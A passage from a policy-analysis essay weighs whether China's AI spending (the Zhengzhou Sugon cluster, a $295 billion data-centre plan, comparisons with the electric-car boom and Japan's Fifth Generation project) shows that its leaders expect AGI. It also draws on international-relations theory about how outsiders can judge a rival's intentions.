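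In April, China Daily's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026) described the site as the country's largest computing cluster dedicated to "AI for Science", the use of AI models in research such as drug discovery. By July, official descriptions also included training and running large models. Other uses listed by People's Daily include weather forecasting, materials, energy exploration and industrial simulation. The network offers each new user 200 free chip-hours, enough to run one chip for about eight days, and its chief engineer says even secondary-school pupils can use it. Neither People's Daily nor Sugon's launch text, in 今日热点网's *曙光8000正式落成，国产AI基础设施正式迈入十万卡时代* (2026), names a frontier lab among the users.

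The number of jobs also suggests that many users shared the cluster. People's Daily reports that the cluster ran at full capacity in its first week and handled more than 150,000 jobs a day. A hundred thousand chips provide 2.4 million chip-hours a day, so the average job used at most 16 chip-hours. A training run that kept 10,000 chips busy for a month would use 7.2 million chip-hours. There could have been one huge job among many tiny ones, but even if a lab had taken half the cluster, thousands of other users would have been sharing the rest. Sugon's launch text says that more than 70 applications had been scaled up to 10,000 chips, but doesn't mention any that used all 100,000.

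A project that gathered a very large share of the country's chips would be strong evidence of AGI expectations, but Zhengzhou has only a small share. Sugon's filing gives a capacity of just over 5 EFLOPS (quintillion calculations a second) for a cluster of 10,240 chips, which implies about 50 EFLOPS for 100,000 chips. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) puts China's total AI computing capacity in June at 2,185 EFLOPS. If both figures count calculations in the same way, Zhengzhou has a little over 2% of that capacity.

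Self-sufficiency explains the cluster's size fairly well, since Chinese chips are weaker. Sinolytics, a consultancy, calls such large linked systems "a workaround, not a cure" for China's shortage of computing power. Chinese chipmakers also need to show potential customers that their products work at scale.

Provincial ambition also seems to have helped. Henan Daily's *算力，凭什么“选中”郑州？* (2026) presents the cluster as part of Henan's change from a transport hub to a computing hub, and wrongly calls it the only single cluster of its size in the world. The province aims for more than 120 EFLOPS by the end of 2026, and this site could supply about two-fifths of that.

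As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a leadership that expects AGI had a 60% chance of having a shared cluster like this by mid-2026, and a leadership that doesn't had a 45% chance. An analyst who began with a 20% probability that the leadership expects AGI should then raise it to 25%. The cluster is only weak evidence that the leadership expects AGI, though it does remove a good argument against that view, which was that China builds nothing on this scale. The evidence would be much stronger if one lab had the whole cluster to itself for months at a time.

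Sugon has started work on a second 100,000-chip system with a Beijing institute that applies AI to science. Xinhua quotes a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who thinks clusters of this size are moving from landmark projects to regular deployment. If so, the number of chips at one site will become weaker evidence of belief in AGI, and who can use them will matter more.

### Funded, crowded and pruned

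China's leaders could fund AI the way they funded earlier favoured industries without holding any special belief about it. Wang compares AI with electric cars in some detail, and more briefly with solar panels.

Subsidies, tax breaks and easy access to local production licences drew about 500 electric-car ventures into the market between 2015 and 2019. Around 400 of them closed after 2020, when the government began to phase out subsidies and competition intensified. A price war forced the survivors to cut costs so far that they could undercut foreign rivals. In 2025 BYD sold about 38% more battery-electric cars than Tesla.

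Much of this has happened in AI too. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, about 40% of the world's total, and many were nearly identical. More than 150 manufacturers started making humanoid robots within two years. Developers proposed over 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024 and have since scrapped more than 100. The price software developers pay to use Chinese models fell by over 90%, and some of the companies that make them are now shutting down or changing business. The survivors are looking for customers abroad. In March 2026 Chinese models made up about 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models.

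The pruning may not have gone as far in AI as it did in electric cars, where about 80% of ventures closed. Wang reports that roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies have dissolved or deregistered in the past two years. That would be less than 6% of the 1.4 million AI firms that Beraja and colleagues found in their broad count of the Chinese industry.

Beijing also seems to be responding to the waste as it has in other industries. Xi has called for an end to "disorderly" price competition, and the Politburo has started a campaign against "involution", the Chinese term for increasingly fierce competition over shrinking returns. Wang finds the same problem in electric cars, solar panels and food delivery. Many of the industry observers Wang describes doubt that Beijing will enforce the campaign strictly, because overcapacity makes AI cheaper and so helps it spread through the economy. Tolerating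 waste for this reason would make sense if Beijing wanted widespread adoption, but if it wanted AGI, it would have more reason to worry about chips sitting in the wrong places.

The government has also treated AI differently from electric cars and solar panels in some ways, not all of them favourable. Carmakers could easily get licences, but Baidu had to wait months to release its chatbot to the public in 2023 while regulators finished writing the rules for generative AI. ChinaTalk's Skeptic takes the delay as a sign that the government is willing to slow AI down for the sake of control and social stability. The regulators were probably concerned about what chatbots might say, so the delay is weak evidence about the government's views on AGI. But a government that thought it was in a race would have had a reason to hurry the regulators.

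The national AI fund's direct stake in DeepSeek fits the usual pattern less well, but it is small, and wanting a say in a national champion is an ordinary motive. AI companies also face a foreign cut-off of chips, their most important component, which explains much of the extra chip funding.

The leadership's worry about losing control of AI is the hardest evidence to explain as ordinary industrial policy, because products such as solar panels don't raise that worry. But it doesn't show that Xi expects AGI soon.

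The comparison makes AGI expectations less necessary to explain the spending, but it can't rule them out. If the Politburo became convinced that AGI was near, it would still have to work through the same ministries, funds and local officials, and its first year of spending might look much like the electric-car boom. The comparison will be more useful when the leading labs run short of money. Under ordinary industrial policy, Beijing could let most of them fail, as it did with the carmakers. If it expected AGI, it would be more likely to merge them and pool their researchers and chips.

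### The $295 billion data-centre plan

The largest programme to test against the table is a planned national network of data centres. Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* described it in June 2026, citing unnamed sources who said discussions were at an early stage. The planning agency gave its own account of computing investment seven weeks later, at a press conference reported by Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) and 刘.

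| | Bloomberg, 9 June | Planning agency, 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years | 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new direct investment, 2026 to 2030 |
| Main payers | government bonds and state investment funds | companies |
| Chinese technology | at least 80% | no share given |
| Status | a draft that could change | an estimate by unnamed institutions |

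Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) identifies the 2 trillion yuan as a forecast officials made in January 2025, and no official text seems to confirm it as a new budget.

The two accounts may still be compatible. Bloomberg's figure leaves out private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which the agency's figure appears to include. In official Chinese usage, "companies" also covers state-owned ones such as China Mobile, which Bloomberg says would run most of the new centres with China Telecom. If China Mobile built a data centre with money from government bonds, the spending could appear as the state's in one account and a company's in the other. The Straits Times' *Six Networks* (2026) lists government bonds, policy banks, private investors and corporations as funding sources for the wider programme.

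Neither figure is large next to what companies already plan. Even the agency's average of 800 billion yuan a year is below Rhodium Group's forecast of 932 billion for 2026. Either the agency is counting fewer kinds of spending than Rhodium, or its estimate is too low.

The 80% rule for Chinese technology also depends on Bloomberg's sources. Singh notes in *China Prepares $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* that Chinese regulators had already told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips, which makes the rule believable. The remaining 20% could be equipment other than chips, or the planners may have relaxed the earlier rule.

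Stimulus explains more of this plan than of most AI spending. The computing network is one of the "Six Networks", along with water, electricity, telecommunications, underground pipes and logistics. 刘 quotes the planning agency's spokesperson, who called the six a major measure to expand domestic demand and said officials wanted construction under way as soon as possible. In *又一万亿级投资周期开启！“算”出我国数字经济新底座* (2026), CCTV compared the computing network to high-speed rail and promised around a million jobs. The jobs figure deserves little trust, because officials often promise growth to win support. But grouping data centres with water and underground pipes makes sense mainly if planners see them all as infrastructure investment.

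The expected investment also suggests motives other than belief in AGI. The agency expects about 5 trillion yuan of investment in underground pipes by 2030 and over 5 trillion in the power grid, compared with 4 trillion in computing. Leaders who expected AGI would also need a better grid, but they would have no special reason to spend more on pipes than on computing.

Ordinary industrial policy explains the network's purpose. Bloomberg says it would help spread AI through healthcare, transport and city management, and an analyst quoted in Semafor's *China’s $300 billion plan to build more data centers* (2026) called "the economy as a whole" the main beneficiary. The national computing marketplace already has more than 10,000 business customers and over 200 suppliers, according to Xinhua. CCTV reports that pooling jobs across the supercomputing network raised the share of its capacity in use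 from under 50% to 100%.

Self-sufficiency explains the chip rule, and stimulus partly explains it too, since money spent on imported chips creates little work in China. Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* notes that limited Chinese chip production could hinder the plan to link the centres by 2028. Promotion doesn't explain why central planners drafted the plan, but it could affect how provinces carry it out, because the layout's eight hubs, ten clusters and three zones for coordinating computing with electricity are titles worth competing for.

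The design is a poor fit for a race to AGI. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, so they need to be close together. Sugon says its equipment passes a message within a cluster in less than a microsecond. CCTV says the delay between the national hubs can be up to 20 milliseconds, about 20,000 times as long. Labs can split a training run between distant sites, but it is difficult. A national network is much better suited to serving many separate customers who don't mind where their jobs run.

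The four other motives leave little unexplained. Bloomberg says the plan is moving ahead while mounting government debt holds back other spending. Expecting AGI could lead a government to make that sacrifice, but the same programme also pays for pipes and waterworks, so computing isn't being singled out. The 2028 date for connecting the network suggests some urgency, though China already has a 2027 target for a secure supply of AI technology. Bloomberg also describes an ambition to surpass the United States in AI, but a government can want to lead an industry without expecting AGI.

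A state-run network might also be useful as insurance. If the leadership changed its mind about AGI in 2029, it would already control many data centres and could hand some of them to a lab. Planners who gave AGI a small chance might like that option, but planners who gave it no chance would build the same network. The plan is therefore very weak evidence that the leadership expects AGI.

### Signs to look for

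ChinaTalk suggested in 2025 that radical centralisation of resources, together with a change of tone in public statements, could signal a real shift. The historical model is "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era effort that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. Xi has invoked it in general terms, but ChinaTalk found no sign of a "whole nation" effort to build AGI. Zhengzhou and the Six Networks don't amount to one either. Several developments would be much stronger evidence:

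- The state gives one lab, or a few labs working together, most of a very large cluster for months. Zhengzhou and its successor are obvious places to watch. Military work would be the main rival explanation, so it would matter whether the lab was training a general model.
- Beijing takes chips away from paying customers, for example by ordering ByteDance or Alibaba to hand over part of its best hardware to a national project. Industrial policy, promotion and stimulus would all be reasons not to do this, because it would hurt successful companies.
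- The government drops the preference for Chinese chips in frontier training and imports every advanced chip it can get. This would put computing power now ahead of self-sufficiency later.
- Planners cut something the leadership clearly cares about, such as the power grid or the Big Fund's chip factories, and move the money to training. A cut to a programme that was already failing would mean much less.
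- Secrecy tightens sharply across all the leading labs. The government might stop them from publishing models and research, restrict their staff's travel and stop reporting on its largest clusters.

Secrecy is the hardest sign to interpret, because companies have commercial reasons to keep their models private, and Beijing might restrict foreign access to protect an industry's lead. A government secrecy order would be stronger evidence of belief in AGI if it also covered labs that wanted to publish their models, since those labs would lose the foreign users they have worked to attract. So far, the largest known cluster, Sugon 8000, has not been kept secret. The World AI Conference in Shanghai displayed it as one of ten star exhibits a week after its launch.

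A single decision by the leadership could cause all of these signs, so they wouldn't be independent evidence. A small project might escape notice, particularly if it used an existing company's data centre, but a large one would need electricity, buildings and tens of thousands of chips that other customers wanted.

Other developments would count against belief in AGI as a motive. The most useful evidence would be how the government used its chips if the shortage ended. If Chinese chipmakers could supply every lab and the government still spread its own chips among hospitals, factories and schoolchildren, scarcity would no longer explain why it hadn't built a national training project.

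## Whether the motives can be separated at all

The tests for telling the motives apart assume that somebody in China has a main motive, that outsiders can recognise it, and that it affects what China does. Critics have challenged all three assumptions, and some of their objections are partly right.

### No single believer

Leaders, ministries, city governments and companies in China decide separately how much to spend on AI, and they hold different views, so a single answer about what China believes could be wrong about most of them.

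The political scientist Graham Allison made the general argument in *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis. Most accounts of the crisis had treated each superpower as one person choosing the best way to reach a goal. Allison offered two alternatives. In one, governments act through large organisations, which follow their own routines. In the other, known as bureaucratic politics, officials with different aims bargain, and the outcome may be something none of them wanted.

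Routine could explain why Soviet crews didn't camouflage their missile sites in Cuba, even though Moscow wanted to keep them secret. In Allison's account, the crews built the sites as they did at home, where they had no need to hide them. Analysts of Chinese data centres could similarly read a national purpose into something a provincial office does out of habit.

In 2026, Beijing let several companies import only about 10,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. The limit might have been a compromise between officials who wanted to help the AI companies and others who wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers, in which case it may not reflect anyone's beliefs about AGI.

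We can avoid much of this problem by asking about one actor at a time, such as Xi, the planning agency or ByteDance. We also need to specify a date, because people change their minds. ChinaTalk gives the example of Zhu Xiaohu, a prominent Chinese investor who dismissed believers in AGI as "delusional" in early 2024. A year later, he said DeepSeek was almost enough to make him believe in AGI.

Stephen Krasner criticized the bureaucratic politics model in 1972, arguing that American presidents choose and can overrule the officials who bargain over policy, so major decisions still reflect what the president wants. This applies even more to Xi, who has fewer rivals and faces no elections. A national decision about American chips probably reflects what Xi wants, or at least tolerates, but a city's decision to offer computing vouchers may not.

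An official's job is also a poor guide to their beliefs. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), Yarhi-Milo studied how American and British leaders judged their adversaries. She found no support for the bureaucratic theory that Cyrus Vance, President Carter's secretary of state, and Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's defence secretary, saw the Soviet Union in whatever way suited their departments. Both men defended their views long after leaving office. China's industry minister could therefore expect AGI soon while running a ministry that mostly promotes factory automation.

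Asking about named actors makes the question clearer, but the evidence is thinnest for Xi, whose beliefs matter most.

### Motives that depend on one another

A leader may want chips for growth, security and AGI at once, and each reason can strengthen the others. Johnson says the party treats frontier research and the wide use of AI as "mutually reinforcing". If so, it may be meaningless to say, for example, that AGI expectations account for 30% of Chinese spending and other motives for 70%.

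The earlier invented example of a chip cut-off illustrates the problem. Leaders who expected AGI would spend up to 800 billion yuan to prevent a cut-off, and leaders who didn't would spend up to 400 billion. Belief in AGI therefore seems to account for half of the spending. But without the fear of a cut-off they would spend nothing, so that fear seems to account for all of it, and the two shares add up to 150%.

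The shares can also add up to zero. Suppose a chip factory costs 100 billion yuan, and leaders think it is worth 110 billion for self-sufficiency alone and another 120 billion for AGI. They would still build it if either motive disappeared, so the share that depends on each motive is zero.

Asking what would change if one motive disappeared makes more sense, because that question can be answered even when the spending can't be divided into shares for each motive. In the first example, leaders who stopped expecting AGI would halve the maximum they were willing to spend. In the second, they would build the same factory, though they might give its chips to different customers.

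Events sometimes weaken one motive more than the others. A lasting agreement on chip sales would reduce the need for self-sufficiency, and a property recovery would reduce the need for stimulus. If AI models stopped improving for two years and China kept building huge training clusters, AGI expectations would look less important. But motives rarely change one at a time. A chip agreement would probably come with better relations overall, which might also make Beijing less worried about who reaches AGI first.

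In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) describes a similar problem with China's claims in the South China Sea. China might want the area for its natural resources, for military power, for control of shipping or for reasons of national identity. The United States cares much more about some of these motives than others. Yoder compares the problem to an equation with more than one unknown, because outsiders don't know what China wants on the issues that matter to them or how much China cares about those issues.

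Beijing has a reason to emphasise whichever motive for its AI spending worries other countries least, which would be improving factories and hospitals. It would have that reason even if its main aim were different, so its explanations are weak evidence of why it is spending.

### Whether outsiders can know intentions

China could hide an AGI programme to avoid tighter chip controls. It could also exaggerate one to attract investors, or to persuade Washington that the controls had failed.

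The political scientist Sebastian Rosato doubts that great powers can ever be confident about one another's intentions. In the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), Rosato points out that even in democracies only a handful of people know the plans for using force against major rivals, and those people can lie. Aggressive states have reason to look peaceful, and peaceful ones may want to look aggressive to deter attackers.

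Rosato writes about plans to threaten or use force, not expectations about a technology. A leader can expect AGI without acting on it, so the belief may be even harder to detect than a war plan. But a national project to build AGI would need chips, electricity and thousands of people. Rosato's pessimism therefore applies better to Xi's private beliefs, or to a small secret programme, than to a national mobilisation.

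Rosato also argues that intentions can change, because new leaders come to power and existing ones rethink their plans. Even a perfect account of what Xi expects today could be out of date after one impressive new model, so analysts of China's AI policy would need to keep revising their estimates.

Other scholars are less pessimistic, and Glaser, Kydd and colleagues responded to Rosato in *Correspondence* (2015). The debate draws on older work by Robert Jervis. According to Snyder's *Robert Jervis* (2000), Jervis distinguished signals, which anyone can send easily, from indices, which are hard to fake because faking them would be too damaging or because they are too much a part of the actor's nature. Xi's description of AI as a "trusted tool" is a signal. Turning away American chips is closer to an index, because a leadership that urgently wanted them for training would lose a lot by pretending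 otherwise.

Jervis also examined how governments manipulate indices. A sign may become less reliable once everyone knows about it. For example, if Beijing knew that foreign analysts were looking for a single lab using a giant cluster, it could register the lab's jobs under several names.

Jervis's later work argues that observers tend to see what they expect, overestimate how much a rival intends to harm them, and underestimate how much the rival is reacting to their own actions. Americans are therefore likely to overestimate the ambition behind China's chip factories and underestimate how much the factories are a response to American export controls.

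Andrew Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, concluded that a costly action can build trust if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which costly signals had effects in the direction that Kydd's model predicts.

A useful signal from China would require a leadership racing to AGI to give up much more than one that mainly wants better factories. One candidate is an agreement to limit the largest training runs, with foreign inspections of data centres. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leadership would accept such an agreement 5% of the time if it expected AGI and 40% of the time if it didn't. An analyst who began with a 20% probability that the leadership expects AGI should lower it to 3% if Beijing accepted, but raise it only to 28%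 if Beijing refused.

If China refused inspections, the analyst would learn little, because even a leadership with no interest in AGI might worry that inspectors would steal secrets or identify targets. Yoder argues that this problem is common because the gestures that best reassure a rival often make even an honest country less safe.

Yoder also argues that a rising country's cooperative behaviour is hard to interpret while the country is still weak, because it has reason to cooperate whatever it plans to do later. China still needs American chips, so it has a reason to sound modest about AGI. Its behaviour will be more informative once Chinese chipmakers can meet its needs.

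In a letter in *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026) about China's broader aims, Ghiselli and Hall respond to the article "What Does China Want?" and warn against relying on how often official texts use a term. A count of mentions of "the United States" misses the euphemisms that Beijing usually uses to attack it. Counting references to AGI could fail in the same way if officials preferred a vaguer phrase. But vaguer phrases often have ordinary meanings too, so counting them could also mislead.

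### When a shortage looks like doubt

Governments that lack chips or money may spend little even if they have great ambitions. Anyone who infers their intentions from things that can be counted could mistake a shortage for doubt about AGI. Yarhi-Milo found that intelligence services rely heavily on such counts, but did not assess whether their conclusions were correct.

The study used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, along with interviews, to examine how Britain viewed Nazi Germany and how the Carter and Reagan administrations viewed the Soviet Union. It found that political leaders relied heavily on their personal impressions of the other side's leaders, while intelligence services inferred intentions mainly from weapons and troops, which they could track over time. In the Chinese case, an American president might judge Xi's plans from how he behaves at a summit,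 while analysts might count chips and data centres. Neither method directly measures what Xi expects from AGI.

In the mid-1930s the British Chiefs of Staff judged that Germany was rearming too slowly to defeat Britain in 1939, and was therefore unlikely to risk war. In April 1938 they thought the German army wouldn't be ready before January 1942, but the war began in September 1939. The chiefs had inferred Germany's intentions from the limits of its military capability.

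An analyst could make the same mistake about a Chinese lab that can't get chips. One way to avoid it is to look at how much strain the spending causes. By early 1939 British military intelligence had noticed that Germany was rearming faster than its economy could sustain, which suggested more determination than its number of divisions alone did.

By this measure, China as a whole isn't straining to build AGI. AI is likely to make up only about 2% of the country's investment even in 2027. The internet companies are making a greater effort. In the first half of 2026, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent more than their businesses brought in. They may simply be responding to customers, but their spending is better evidence of high expectations than the state's.

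How companies and the leadership act when the chip shortage eases also helps to separate their motives. Beijing turned away most of the Nvidia H200 chips that Chinese companies wanted, so the shortage explains the companies' restraint much better than the leadership's.

Analysts can also reason in a circle. Yarhi-Milo found that American intelligence reports used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces, then used those estimates to infer Soviet intentions. Someone convinced that China is racing to AGI might assume that smuggled chips are filling secret data centres, then cite those data centres as evidence of a race.

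### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Americans have misjudged an Asian rival's AI programme before. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers, after those based on vacuum tubes, transistors and successive kinds of chip. The new machines were meant to use many processors at once and draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge, so that people could tell them what they wanted instead of writing detailed programs.

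Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Project cost 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers, according to Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*. It spent roughly $40 million a year. The project had no military role, and its planners didn't intend to sell the computers it produced.

Many Americans nevertheless saw the Japanese project as a threat to their lead in computing. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck warned of Japan's "computer challenge to the world". American computer companies formed a research consortium in Austin, Texas. The Defense Department started a programme on intelligent machines, including self-driving tanks. Over the following decade it spent about $1 billion on the programme, more than twice the cost of the Japanese project that had helped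 to inspire it.

The American response had mixed motives too. The Pentagon wanted intelligent weapons for its own reasons, and computer scientists who warned about Japan could expect more research money if politicians believed them. Someone in Tokyo trying to judge American beliefs about AI from the Pentagon's budget would have faced the same difficulty that analysts of China face now.

Japan didn't take the lead in computing. According to a June 1992 New York Times report reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, the project had missed many of its goals and hadn't produced the technology that Japanese computer companies wanted. The industry had moved in another direction. The government offered to give the software away, even to foreigners.

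The project's outside evaluators disagreed about how much this mattered. Gallaire, in *Report on FGCS Project*, had never expected the most ambitious parts of the plan to succeed, but was disappointed that so few people were using the technology. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, thought the public had mistaken a long-term vision for the project's final targets. Bibel judged the project's economic impact so far to be close to zero, but thought economic impact was the wrong test for basic research. The project trained hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers, and *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* credits it with raising Japan's standing in international research.

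Americans could have noticed some of this earlier. The budget was small for a national attempt to dominate computing, and the engineers were on three-year assignments from their companies. By 1989, American scientists who worked with the project were describing it as completely open, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). Its researchers published in journals and were then using 64 processors at once, although the original plan called for 1,000.

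The project's leaders may well have believed in their vision of intelligent machines. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who ran it, later spoke of having failed to achieve "such grand goals". But a ministry can fund a project without sharing its leaders' beliefs, and Americans couldn't tell from Fuchi's ambitions how much Japan would sacrifice to achieve them. Liang Wenfeng's ambitions for DeepSeek are similarly weak evidence about the Chinese government.

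Garvey (2020), in *“AI for Social Good” and the First AI Arms Race*, compares the episode with today's competition between the United States and China. But Japan was an American ally whose project chose a technology that turned out to be a poor bet, while China is a military rival whose labs are already close to the frontier. The Japanese case is a good reason not to take bold plans at face value, but it doesn't make a false alarm about China more likely than a missed threat, which was the mistake British intelligence made about Germany.

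### Does the motive matter?

Some people would say the distinction doesn't matter, because China will become more capable whatever its reasons for spending. Chips bought for hospitals can train a frontier model if the government takes them over. Engineers trained in factory automation can move to a lab. Doshi and colleagues make a similar argument, that even if Beijing's aims have stayed the same, it has become more willing to take risks as its power has grown.

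Motive affects what the money buys. Japan spent ten years on specialised computers and got trained engineers but not the computing industry it wanted. Many Chinese cities bought chips too weak to train large models. Moving better chips into one cluster and connecting them properly would take time, which could matter a great deal if the race to AGI came down to months.

Motive also affects how other countries should respond. Suppose the United States has to choose whether to prepare for a race, and p is the probability that China is racing. Let A be the cost of preparing for a race that isn't happening, and B the cost of failing to prepare for one that is. Preparing is the better choice when

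p × B > (1 − p) × A

If B is three times A, the United States should prepare when p is above 25%. If B is nine times A, the threshold is 10%, so an analyst who lowered an estimate of p from 20% to 9% would have reason to change the recommendation. If B is 99 times A, the threshold is 1%, and the evidence now available about China's motives is unlikely to change the decision.

Someone who thinks that losing a race to AGI would be permanent will set B very high. If the United States mistook a race for industrial policy, it might sell China too many advanced chips, protect its own labs poorly, or sign an agreement without inspections. It might have little time left to correct the mistake once it became obvious.

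If Americans make the opposite mistake and believe China is racing to AGI when it isn't, companies could rush safety tests to beat it, and Washington could miss a chance to agree on limits that Beijing would have accepted. American preparations for a race could also provoke one. Rosato describes how rivals who are uncertain about each other strengthen their forces and alliances, which makes each of them feel less safe. American chip controls have already given China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and an American race to AGI could persuade Chinese leaders that they need to race too.

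Misreading China's motives can also have an economic cost. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* warns that the United States is becoming dependent on one route to growth, which requires advanced chips, enormous data centres and ever larger models. It reports that American GDP, excluding information-processing equipment and software, grew by only 0.1% in the first half of 2025. Companies have commercial reasons to invest this way, so a misreading of China explains the dependence at most in part, but politicians who believe in a race may be slower to question it.

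They may also neglect the competition that China is trying to win. CSIS counts about 2 million factory robots in China in 2024, compared with 394,000 in the United States. It isn't clear which country is ahead in overall AI use. In one 2024 survey, 83% of Chinese organisations said they used generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones. Microsoft later estimated that 26% of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15% of working-age Chinese. If Beijing mainly wants widespread adoption, these figures matter more than the size of its largest computing cluster.

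The United States can decide each policy separately. Better security at AI labs would be useful even if China weren't racing, because labs also need protection from criminals and other governments. Skipping safety tests to save a few weeks would make sense only if there were a close race and those weeks could decide it. The case for skipping them therefore depends much more on China's motives than the case for better security does.
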